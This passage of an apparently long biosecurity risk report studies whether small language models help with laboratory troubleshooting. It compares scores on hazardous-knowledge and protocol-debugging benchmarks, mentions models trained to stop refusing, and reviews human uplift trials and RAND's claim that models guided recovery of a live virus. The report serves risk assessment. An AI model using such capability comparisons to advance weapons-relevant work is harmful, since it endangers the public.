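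|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 75.3 | | 64.3 | |
| Llama student, 70B | 71.8 | 95% | 58.0 | 90% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 65.9 | 88% | 51.2 | 80% |
| Llama student, 8B | 51.1 | 68% | 33.2 | 52% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 42.3 | 56% | 22.8 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.9 | 76% | 40.7 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.5 | 72% | 36.0 | 56% |

Every student keeps a smaller share of R1's score on reasoning-heavy questions than on other questions, and the gap is widest for the smallest models. The pattern remains without MedXpertQA, although at 32B the gap shrinks to 86% on reasoning-heavy questions against 89% on the others. The 7B student is close to guessing on reasoning-heavy cases, scoring 27.6% on those from the four-option US licensing exam, where chance is 25%.

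Both small students also trail ordinary models of their size on both kinds of question. The Llama comparison is fairer because that student started from a general model. The Llama student is 6 points behind on knowledge-heavy questions and 8 points behind on reasoning-heavy ones. GPQA is the only one of the 11 tests on which either small student clearly beats its ordinary counterpart. As with the truthfulness tests, some of the students' losses may come from answers in an unusable format.

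The pattern in the table doesn't prove that the students reason badly, because missing knowledge alone can produce all of it. Reasoning-heavy questions usually need more facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R1 has each necessary fact 95% of the time, a student has it 75% of the time, and both reason perfectly. On questions that need one fact they score 95% and 75%, so the student keeps 79% of R1's score. On questions that need three facts they score $0.95^3$, or 86%, and $0.75^3$, or 42%, so the student keeps only 49%. Whether a student lacks facts or reasoning ability hardly matters to a user if the model has to work closed-book, since the answer is wrong either way, but it matters a great deal if someone can supply the facts.

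Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued in an earlier version of the study, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, that a search tool can supply facts but can't easily weigh vague symptoms and competing diagnoses. Their results partly contradict this. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two retrieved worked cases similar to each question, it scored 43.5% on reasoning-heavy questions, a small gain of about 3 points over step-by-step prompting alone.

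Another of their tests is closer to troubleshooting, which often means giving up a wrong first guess. They began each model's answer with a tentative wrong diagnosis and let the model continue. Accuracy fell by 5% of its original value for R1 and by 8% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The accuracy of MedReason-8B, an 8-billion-parameter medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, and in most of its failures it repeated the wrong diagnosis. The weakness comes partly from training. When Thapa and colleagues put wrong first guesses into a quarter of the training examples for another 8B model, its accuracy loss shrank from 19% to 5%. They did not run the wrong-diagnosis test on the R1 students.

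### Does the training recipe explain the poor transfer?

The results above may not hold for newer models, because they come from a few small models from early 2025 and developers have since improved the training data and methods. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained one general model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone in three ways: on a larger model's long solutions, on its short solutions, and by reinforcement learning. The starting model was the same each time, so any change comes from the training.

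| Test | Before training | Long solutions | Short solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| HeadQA (health exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics transfer to other subjects, while gains from training on solutions often do not. But the difference between the methods is small on health exams. Both raised AIME scores by about 40 points, while one lowered the HeadQA score by 3 points and the other raised it by 3.

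The planning row is weak evidence that mathematical reasoning became planning ability. Training on mathematics raised the planning score sixfold, but training on short solutions raised it just as much and barely improved the model's mathematics. The base model had not been trained to follow instructions, so much of the gain probably came from learning to answer questions in the expected form.

Other studies disagree about how far mathematical reasoning transfers. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on long mathematical solutions consistently helped with other reasoning tasks, while short solutions helped little or not at all. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other mathematics tests but only to a limited extent to code,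 science and logic, and that the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle. The training method alone therefore doesn't determine how far reasoning transfers.

The subject of the training examples seems to matter more. Thapa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,000 medical questions with R1's written solutions, and its score on reasoning-heavy questions rose to 47.1%. Training on the same questions with only the final answers gave 38.3%. Reasoning distillation therefore does work in medicine when the worked examples are medical. The team's 32B model, which also had reinforcement learning on hard medical questions, scored 56.5% on reasoning-heavy questions, 5 points above the 32B R1 student. If an open model distilled on mathematics scores poorly, later versions may still do better, because others can continue the training with examples from a new field.

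According to *MedThink* (2026), most medical distillation methods pass on the teacher's reasoning patterns without checking whether the student has the knowledge to apply them, and they don't identify whether a wrong diagnosis came from a missing fact or a bad inference. The MedThink method first builds up the student's medical knowledge, then has the teacher correct the student's reasoning.

### Small models on medical exams in 2026

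Newer small models do much better on the same exams. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models in September 2026. Qwen 3.5 9B, which fits on a laptop, scored 91.9% on the US licensing exam, above the 87% reference score for human experts. MedGemma 4B, a phone-sized medical model that Google released in 2025, scored 85.6%. In the earlier tests by Thapa and colleagues, R1 scored 90.3%, about level with Qwen, but its 8B student scored only 50.8%.

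These results show that a small model can contain a lot of medical knowledge, but not that the skill came from mathematics, because the developers could have trained the models on medical text and questions. Memory of the test questions may also raise scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave each model only the answer options and asked it to write the missing question, and the best models reproduced about a quarter of the questions. Accuracy was 7 points higher on the questions a model could reproduce, but most of its correct answers were to questions it could not reproduce.

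The answer options help much more. Without them, average accuracy across 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and larger models' lead over smaller ones from the same developer grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points. Someone with a real problem has no list of four options, so multiple-choice scores overstate how useful these models are, especially the small ones.

With the answer options shown, the gap between small and large models varied by test but did not rise steadily with the share of reasoning-heavy questions. It was 8.8 points on the US licensing exam, where the classifier labelled about two-thirds of the questions reasoning-heavy, and 10.8 points on MedMCQA, which mostly asks for single facts. It was widest, at 13.4 points, on MedBullets, a set of patient cases that the classifier labelled nearly all reasoning-heavy. The gap was only 1.3 points on PubMedQA, which gives the model a study's abstract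 and asks whether it supports a claim. The R1 students show a similarly small gap on that test, where the 7B student scored 74.5% and R1 scored 77.0%. PubMedQA separates models poorly, because the strongest of the 14 scored only 81.6%. Still, it is the only one of the four tests that supplies the necessary facts, and small models come closest to large ones on it.

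## Is laboratory troubleshooting a matter of reasoning or of knowledge?

Laboratory troubleshooting takes both reasoning and knowledge, and the balance depends on how much information the question supplies. Several benchmarks now test this skill more directly than medical exams do, by giving a model a laboratory protocol or a failed result and scoring whether it finds the fault. Step-by-step reasoning helps small models most when the question includes the protocol, the bad result and a list of possible fixes. Without the result and the list, the best small models find about one in five planted errors, while laboratory scientists find nearly two in five.

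### What it takes to find a fault

In a harmless example, a student tries to copy a gene from baker's yeast with PCR, a routine method for copying DNA, and gets no copies. Each PCR cycle starts by heating the sample to separate the two strands of DNA, but the student follows a protocol that calls for only 65 °C. To find the fault, the student has to know that the strands need about 95 °C to separate and infer that the enzyme can't copy them while they stay together.

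If the protocol is correct but the student left the enzyme on the bench overnight, reading the protocol will not reveal the mistake. A model that reasons well can propose a control, such as a parallel run with fresh enzyme, but knowing which possible cause to check first takes experience.

Such experience is tacit knowledge, and some tacit knowledge is easier to pass on than the rest. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, describes three types. Somatic (bodily) knowledge is muscle memory, such as how to use a pipette. Weak tacit knowledge consists of poorly documented tweaks to a protocol that someone could put into words. Communal tacit knowledge comes from combining many areas of expertise. Sandbrink expects AI assistants to do little to reduce the need for somatic knowledge, but he thinks they could lower the barriers that the other two types create.

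One of Sandbrink's examples is the lead scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons. The scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant protocols but failed at a key laboratory step. Sandbrink suggests that an assistant with tailored instructions and troubleshooting might have helped him complete it. This is a guess about one person, and Sandbrink notes that the cult's programme also failed for other reasons.

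A written test can cover only the weak and communal types, so a high score says nothing about the bodily type.

### What the tests supply

The table lists the main tests. The human scores come from people with laboratory experience, but the test makers chose these people and summarised their scores in different ways, so the scores aren't comparable across rows.

| Test | Format | What the question supplies | What the model must already know | Human score |
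|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice | A published protocol with an error, the bad result and possible fixes | How the method works | 79.0% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Short answer | The same, without the list of fixes | How the method works, in enough detail to propose a fix | 42% (median expert), 54% (consensus) |
| BioLP-Bench | Short answer | A protocol with an error, but no result | Which departures from normal practice matter | 38.4% |
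| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), text only | Select all the true statements | A problem from a virology laboratory and 4 to 10 statements | Practical virology | 21–22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Select all the true statements | A problem from work with human pathogens, and statements | Practical knowledge of particular organisms | 31% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | A question and its options | Hands-on experience, or contact with people who have it | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) |
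| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | An unpublished protocol, and what happened when a step went wrong | Hands-on experience of the method | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

ProtocolQA gives the model the most information in the question itself. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reprints a question about preparing samples for genetic sequencing. The yield is very low, and the model must choose among four changes to the protocol and a fifth option for insufficient information. A model that knows roughly what each step does can work out which change would raise the yield.

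BioLP-Bench gives the model less information. Its 800 cases are built from protocols for 11 common techniques. Each case contains a mistake that would ruin the experiment, and the model must find it while ignoring harmless changes. The model sees no failed result that would point to the faulty step, so it has to know what a normal protocol looks like. A second model grades the answer against the original text.

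Both tests use public protocols, so a model that has memorised the original can find the altered step by comparison, which is recall rather than diagnosis. To avoid this, OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from protocols that are not online. Scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures they had used themselves, and they had to change several steps if they had adapted a published version. They then described realistic mistakes, such as breaking up a tissue sample in the wrong way, and the failures that followed.

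The VCT and HPCT come from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, and the Center for AI Safety. They look harder than they are because of the scoring. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. If it judges each of $n$ statements correctly with probability $q$, and its errors are independent, its expected score is

$$q^n$$

When a question has six statements and all must be judged correctly, a model that is right on 77% of statements scores 21%, and one that is right on 90% scores 53%. Blind guessing scores under 2%. A wide gap between two scores can therefore reflect a modest difference in knowledge, and an expert score of 21% doesn't mean that experts know only a fifth of the material.

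Of the 279 questions in the full VCT, 172 require an image, and developers leave these out when they test text-only models. Laboratory failures often first appear as something visible, such as a strange colour or a missing band on a gel, which a text-only model depends on the user to notice and describe.

### Questions that only experience should answer

OpenAI made its tacit-knowledge and troubleshooting question set with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and never published it. According to the model card, the troubleshooting answers are "known only to people who have tried the protocol themselves". If that were strictly true, a model would fail however well it reasoned, because reasoning can't recover an arbitrary fact missing from its training, as the argument about strangers' birthdays showed.

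However, every model that OpenAI tested, including gpt-oss-120b, scored above 63%, the 80th percentile of its PhD experts. None reached 80%, the score of the experts' consensus answer. At least three things could explain the high scores. Some of the answers may exist in writing, in theses, forum posts or the troubleshooting pages of equipment manuals. The models may be able to guess the answer from the options alone, as they often can on WMDP. Or the answers may follow from general principles, so that the questions test reasoning more than their writers intended.

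In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's companion study, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b answer each question many times and took the most common choice. This voting did not raise the score. It also did not help on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, but it did on AIME, a math exam. This pattern suggests that most of the model's wrong answers come from missing facts.

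Pooling answers seems to help people. The consensus answer scored 80%, while four in five experts scored 63% or less on their own. Different experts have tried different protocols, so their combined answer draws on more experience than any one of them has. This is communal tacit knowledge in Sandbrink's sense. A hundred samples from one model, by contrast, all draw on the same parameters.

The models did much worse when the questions had no options. On TroubleshootingBench, every model scored below the 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts, which was 36.4%. On the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, every model scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists, which was 42%. (The model card gives 54% as the score of the experts' consensus answer, while Wallace and colleagues describe the same figure as the 80th percentile. The models fall short either way.)

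gpt-oss-120b is strong on written questions about biological knowledge but weak at debugging protocols. Wallace and colleagues also trained a version to do as well as possible on biology, with extra material on debugging, but it still fell short of the experts at that task. OpenAI ran these tests on the 120b model and not on gpt-oss-20b, so they give no direct evidence about a small model.

The open-ended tests, on which models trail experts, are closer to real troubleshooting, where a person has a protocol, a bad result and perhaps a photograph.

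### How small models score

In mid-2025, Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models without tools on ProtocolQA, BioLP-Bench and the biology part of WMDP. The table shows most of the open models. "Thinking" means the model wrote out a chain of thought before answering.

| Model | Parameters | Thinking | ProtocolQA | BioLP-Bench | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7B | No | 19.4 | 8.9 | 73.5 |
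| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | No | 46.3 | 2.3 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | No | 29.6 | 9.1 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | Yes | 52.8 | 12.2 | 78.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24B | No | 47.2 | 14.7 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 32B | No | 36.1 | 8.0 | 80.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | Yes | 57.4 | 21.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | No | 46.3 | 15.4 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | Yes | 63.0 | 18.9 | 83.4 |
| **Large** | | | | | |
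| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 72B | No | 39.8 | 18.2 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 405B | No | 45.4 | 12.0 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 685B | No | 48.1 | 11.4 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 685B | Yes | 76.9 | 20.9 | 86.3 |
| Human experts | | | 79.0 | 38.4 | 60.5 |

(Shanghai AI Lab counts 685 billion parameters for the DeepSeek models, where DeepSeek's own figure for R1 is 671 billion.)

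The tests include no R1 students and no phone-sized models. The smallest model tested that reasons step by step is Qwen3-8B, which runs on a laptop. The students' scores are hard to guess from the table. Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's scores, but the 7B and 8B students did worse than ordinary models of their size on medical questions, so they may also do worse on laboratory biology.

QwQ-32B has the highest BioLP-Bench score of any open model in the study. Shanghai AI Lab writes that all the other open models scored below 20%, but its table lists R1 at 20.9%. QwQ-32B beat R1 by about 6 cases out of 800, so a model that fits on a good laptop did about as well as one with about 20 times as many parameters. On ProtocolQA, however, QwQ-32B scored almost 20 points lower than R1.

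Model size alone explains little of the difference in troubleshooting scores. Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters and no long chain of thought, beat Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3 on BioLP-Bench. On ProtocolQA, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored slightly higher than the 405-billion-parameter one, though part of that gap is noise. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions, and Shanghai AI Lab's scores are consistent with the same number, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

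A high score for hazardous knowledge does not guarantee skill at troubleshooting. In the WMDP column, every model beat the 60.5% average of two experts who worked without outside resources for up to a week. Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.5% on WMDP but 19.4% on ProtocolQA, about what guessing among five options would give. It may have often chosen the insufficient-information option, which would also lower its score.

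Comparing the small models with R1 roughly tests part (a), the claim that small models keep procedural reasoning better than factual recall. After correction for guessing, Qwen3-8B keeps 58% of R1's score on ProtocolQA and 87% on WMDP biology. It also keeps 58% on BioLP-Bench, where guessing adds almost nothing to the score. If troubleshooting counts as reasoning and WMDP as knowledge, this is the opposite of what part (a) predicts. The WMDP share might be too high because many of its questions are guessable, but it would still be 79% if guessing alone scored 50%. WMDP mostly covers material that many texts repeat, which small models retain well. Troubleshooting seems to need rarer facts that they lack, reasoning that they only partly have, or both.

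### Two readings of the reasoning models' lead

Shanghai AI Lab concludes that better reasoning directly improves biological problem-solving. The scores partly support this. R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 29 points on ProtocolQA and by 9.5 on BioLP-Bench. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba made from a Qwen2.5 model, beat Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same tests by 21 and 14 points respectively. But the models in each pair were trained differently after pretraining, and the reasoning models may have been trained on more science as well as more reasoning.

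Qwen3 gives a cleaner comparison because users can turn its thinking on or off. Thinking added 23 points on ProtocolQA at 8B and 17 at 32B, but less than 2 points on WMDP biology at either size. If thinking mainly helped the models recall textbook biology, the WMDP scores should have risen too. This suggests that the models already had the facts and that thinking let them connect a symptom to its cause. In the terms used earlier, many of their failures on ProtocolQA were compute-limited.

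The BioLP-Bench scores, by contrast, suggest that extended thinking adds little to troubleshooting. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B gained 3 points, Qwen3-32B gained 3.5 and Anthropic's hosted Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 2. Most of the variation between models on this test is present with thinking off. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.6% without thinking, more than twice R1's score and above the human experts' score, so its lead doesn't come from a long chain of thought. It could come from more parameters, more biology in the training text or better training of other kinds, but Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes or training data.

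The difference between the two tests may come from what they give the model to reason about. ProtocolQA provides a symptom and a short list of candidate fixes, so the model can check whether each fix would produce the opposite of the symptom. BioLP-Bench provides neither, so the model must notice that something in a long text is abnormal, and it can't reason about a step it has no grounds to suspect. A person who has never done PCR could read "heat to 65 °C" many times without suspecting an error.

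The question format probably accounts for some of the ProtocolQA gain as well. A model that thinks for longer may be more likely to choose a fix over the insufficient-information option. If so, part of the 23-point gain does not reflect better diagnosis.

An experiment at OpenAI complicates the case for knowledge. The company had removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining text and cut several biology datasets in it by about half. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss-120b to do worse than o4-mini on biology tests as a result, but it did about as well after both models had similar training to stop refusals. Troubleshooting scores therefore don't closely follow the amount of biology a model has read. But the remaining text may still be plenty, since thousands of papers describe common laboratory methods. Wallace and colleagues also caution, as a limitation of their study, that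 many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge of the world and not from reasoning, though they don't support this with an experiment.

### Knowledge and reasoning together

A comparison of models from 2025 and 2026 comes closer to separating reasoning from knowledge. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model specialised for code, with three larger open models. MBCT is SecureBio's test of molecular biology troubleshooting and uses the same strict scoring as the VCT. The last column is a multiple-choice test that Meta wrote with outside experts, in which the model must predict the next step in a protocol, correct a step sequence or identify a missing step.

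| Model | Parameters | Thinking | WMDP biology | BioLP-Bench | VCT, text only | HPCT | MBCT | Step order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 32B | Yes | 78.1 | 17.7 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 43.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | Yes | 86.3 | 25.0 | 40.7 | 48.1 | 47.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 400B | No | 86.4 | 15.9 | 27.3 | 39.4 | 41.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480B | No | 83.2 | 12.5 | 25.7 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 51.0 |
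| Human experts | | | | | 22.0 | 31.0 | 33.0 | |

gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick know about the same amount, as far as WMDP can measure it. The one that reasons is 9 points ahead on BioLP-Bench and 13 points ahead on the VCT. CWM also reasons, but its WMDP score is 8 points lower than gpt-oss-120b's, and it trails by 17 points on the VCT and the HPCT. High scores on these tests seem to require both things. A model with plenty of knowledge and no long reasoning, or with long reasoning and less knowledge, ends up much closer to the human score.

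CWM's one clear win over a larger model fits the idea that finding planted errors depends more on inference. It beat Qwen3-Coder, which has 15 times as many parameters, by 5 points on BioLP-Bench, and their margins of error don't overlap. Qwen3-Coder was ahead on WMDP and at least slightly ahead on everything else. These comparisons can't settle the question, because the models come from four developers with different training data. The margins of error on the VCT and HPCT are also 6 to 9 points, because each test has only about 100 questions.

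As measured by the step-order test, putting laboratory steps in order depends mostly on written know-how rather than reasoning. Qwen3-Coder, which doesn't think at length, scored as high as gpt-oss-120b, and CWM came last. Chemistry determines the order of many steps, but the order of others comes from convention or somebody's trial and error, and a model has to remember those.

CWM, a model that runs on a laptop, equals the expert biologists in the last row on three tests of practical troubleshooting. This result is less alarming than it looks. The baseline is demanding, because SecureBio's experts answered questions matched to their own fields, but the scoring gives no credit for a nearly complete answer, and the questions supply the statements to judge. On BioLP-Bench, where the model must produce its own diagnosis, CWM scored 17.7%, less than half of the experts' 38.4%.

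### The gap between small and large open models

Large open models now score well above experts on the tests with supplied statements. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models, including the company's own, Beam. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token. Even at four bits each, the parameters take up about 250 gigabytes of memory, far too much for any laptop that can run CWM.

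On the text-only VCT, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 52%, while experts scored 21.1%. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%. On the HPCT, the 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, with Beam highest, while experts scored 31%. On the MBCT, Beam scored 48.5%, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored highest, at 59.3%.

CWM's VCT score is less than half of Beam's. Meta and Reflection used slightly different releases of the test (101 and 107 text questions), but that can't explain a gap of 28 points. If each question had six statements, the scoring formula would imply that CWM got about 79% of statements right and Beam about 90%. The small model would then make about twice as many errors per statement, which matters for a user who has to act on every statement.

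Shanghai AI Lab stopped testing in July 2025. Judging by the GPQA scores of newer models such as Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026 would probably beat the laboratory scores above. The scores for mid-2025 models are therefore better read as a minimum for what a model running on a laptop can do now.

The most important question for a small model is whether documents can replace the knowledge it lacks. Meta tested this on LitQA, a set of questions whose answers each appear in one scientific paper. The models scored below human experts on their own, but above them when given a tool that searched a collection containing those papers. Search works well for looking up answers like these, but it has not had the same effect on debugging. OpenAI's models could browse the web during the open-ended ProtocolQA test and still scored below the median expert. However, OpenAI had blocked websites that might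 contain the original protocols, which a real user could open and compare with their own.

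## What do trials with people show about the kind of help that matters?

Two trials from February 2026 compared novices who could use frontier language models with novices who had only the internet. On computer-based tasks, the models more than tripled the novices' accuracy. In a physical laboratory, the gains were small and uncertain. Neither trial included a small model or separated help with reasoning from help with facts. The evidence on part (b) of the hypothesis, that procedural reasoning is what gives uplift, is therefore indirect, and much of it suggests that the uplift comes from written know-how instead.

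### Computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours. Ten people, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without language models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and knew some programming, worked on long coding and design tasks. Most of them did only one task, either with or without models. Participants with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

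Average accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, $p/(1-p)$, rather than accuracy itself.

They don't split the results into knowledge, reasoning and protocol tasks. The descriptions of the task sets allow a rough split:

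| Task set | What it mainly asks for | Internet only | With models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Practical problem-solving | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| ABC-Bench, best of three tasks | Programming | 16.7 | 77.8 | |
| Long-Form Virology | A design task in six parts, with the key paper supplied | 58.2 | 53.4 | |

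The trial mainly shows how good the models' answers were and how many of them the participants passed on, so the gains on the two troubleshooting tests are weaker support for part (b) than they appear to be. Under the strict scoring described in the last section, and assuming six statements per question, the VCT scores imply that novices judged about 61% of statements correctly without models and 81% with them. But these questions need facts as well as reasoning, and participants could copy a model's answer. On most task sets, the models alone did better than novices who had their help. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), for instance, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models 25.3%.

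Long-Form Virology comes closest to separating help with finding information from help with reasoning, because every participant received the published paper behind the task and had two hours to read it. The models gave no detectable benefit there. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper changed the task from searching the literature to interpreting it. If so, much of the models' value elsewhere came from finding information. The lack of detectable benefit also counts against part (b), since help with reasoning should matter most on a long task where everyone already has the facts.

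The result is fragile, though. Only 15 people took part, and Zhang and colleagues accidentally left a required section out of their instructions. When the researchers tested four models on this task without human participants, two refused most or all of the requests, so participants may have had requests refused too.

When asked which kind of assistance was most useful, 35% of participants chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information, and 12% chose spotting errors. Zhang and colleagues doubt these ratings. They had language models label the participants' written responses and estimated that access to models raised the share who corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, so they suggest that error correction may explain more of the gain. That would favour part (b), but the interval runs from 6 to 67 points, and the raw difference is much smaller. The labelling found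 at least one major correction for 16.9% of participants with models and 10.3% of those without.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of hands-on work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

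The tasks used harmless materials and together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged each sample didn't know which group it came from.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | 95% interval |
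|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes accurately | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring the amount of an RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
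| Core sequence (cell culture, cloning and virus production) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

(For every task except cell culture, the success rates come from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.)

Four of the 77 people with models and five of the 76 without completed the core sequence, which was the main outcome. Every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect. The clearest gain was in cell culture, where the group with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks. If models had no true effect on four tasks and the results were independent, at least one task would have a P value this low about 10% of the time.

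The researchers then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. It estimates that people are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with AI models as without them, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. The trial gives no sign that this modest gain compounds over a chain of tasks. Compounding over three tasks would give a ratio of about 2.9 ($1.42^3$), but the same statistical model estimates only 1.32 for the whole core sequence.

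The benefit was more consistent for partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into steps and found that more people with models than without got past each of the 22 steps they tracked, except the final step of cloning. Some early steps are easy to pass, such as starting the task or asking for materials, even the wrong ones. Still, the models probably helped more people get started and get further.

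The trial was also too small to rule out a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% on the core sequence. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

### What kind of help moved people forward

The models were most useful in cell culture, where they gave participants step-by-step instructions. A model can recall such instructions from written sources, and a person can look them up. Providing them requires little of the procedural reasoning that part (b) is about, unless the model had to adapt them when something went wrong.

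Cloning needed more reasoning. Participants had the sequences of 17 DNA fragments and two target products, and had to work out which fragments and reagents would produce the targets. Because all the sequence information was available, a model could in principle have solved much of the problem by careful analysis, but the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. The models' reasoning didn't help here, but because it was poor, the trial can't show what good reasoning would have done. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised for biology make fewer errors of this kind.

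Among the 127 of 153 participants who took a nonverbal reasoning test at the end of the trial, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success in cell culture. Earlier biology experience, which varied little in this group, made no difference. The test score mattered almost as much in the group with models (odds ratio 1.84) as in the internet group (1.95). It should have mattered less with models if they had been supplying reasoning that weaker participants lacked. The estimate of this difference is imprecise, and people who try hard may do well on both the test and the experiment. Still, this is the trial's most direct evidence on part (b), and it doesn't support the idea that the models substituted for users' reasoning.

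A smaller pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), gives weak evidence in the other direction. Its participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet laboratory. They had three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. Most of the difference arose on the second day, which had the longest chain of dependent steps and is where help with reasoning should show.

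An expert also gave brief guidance to participants who got stuck, so both groups had some help with troubleshooting, which would hide part of any benefit from o1. (Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three of the five control participants had succeeded after two attempts, but their own description gives one success on each attempt, which makes two.)

In the pilot, an earlier, multimodal version of ChatGPT also made an error that matters at the bench, often telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, but o1's answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

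### Is tacit knowledge still a barrier?

Part (b) would matter little if novices fail because they lack bench skill. Researchers disagree about how much that skill protects against misuse. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

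Brent and McKelvey use historical cases to identify the elements of success in a technical project that a language model can describe in words. In one, a Norwegian ultranationalist carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. In others, people documented how to produce contagious viruses. Brent and McKelvey also held conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and conclude that such models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

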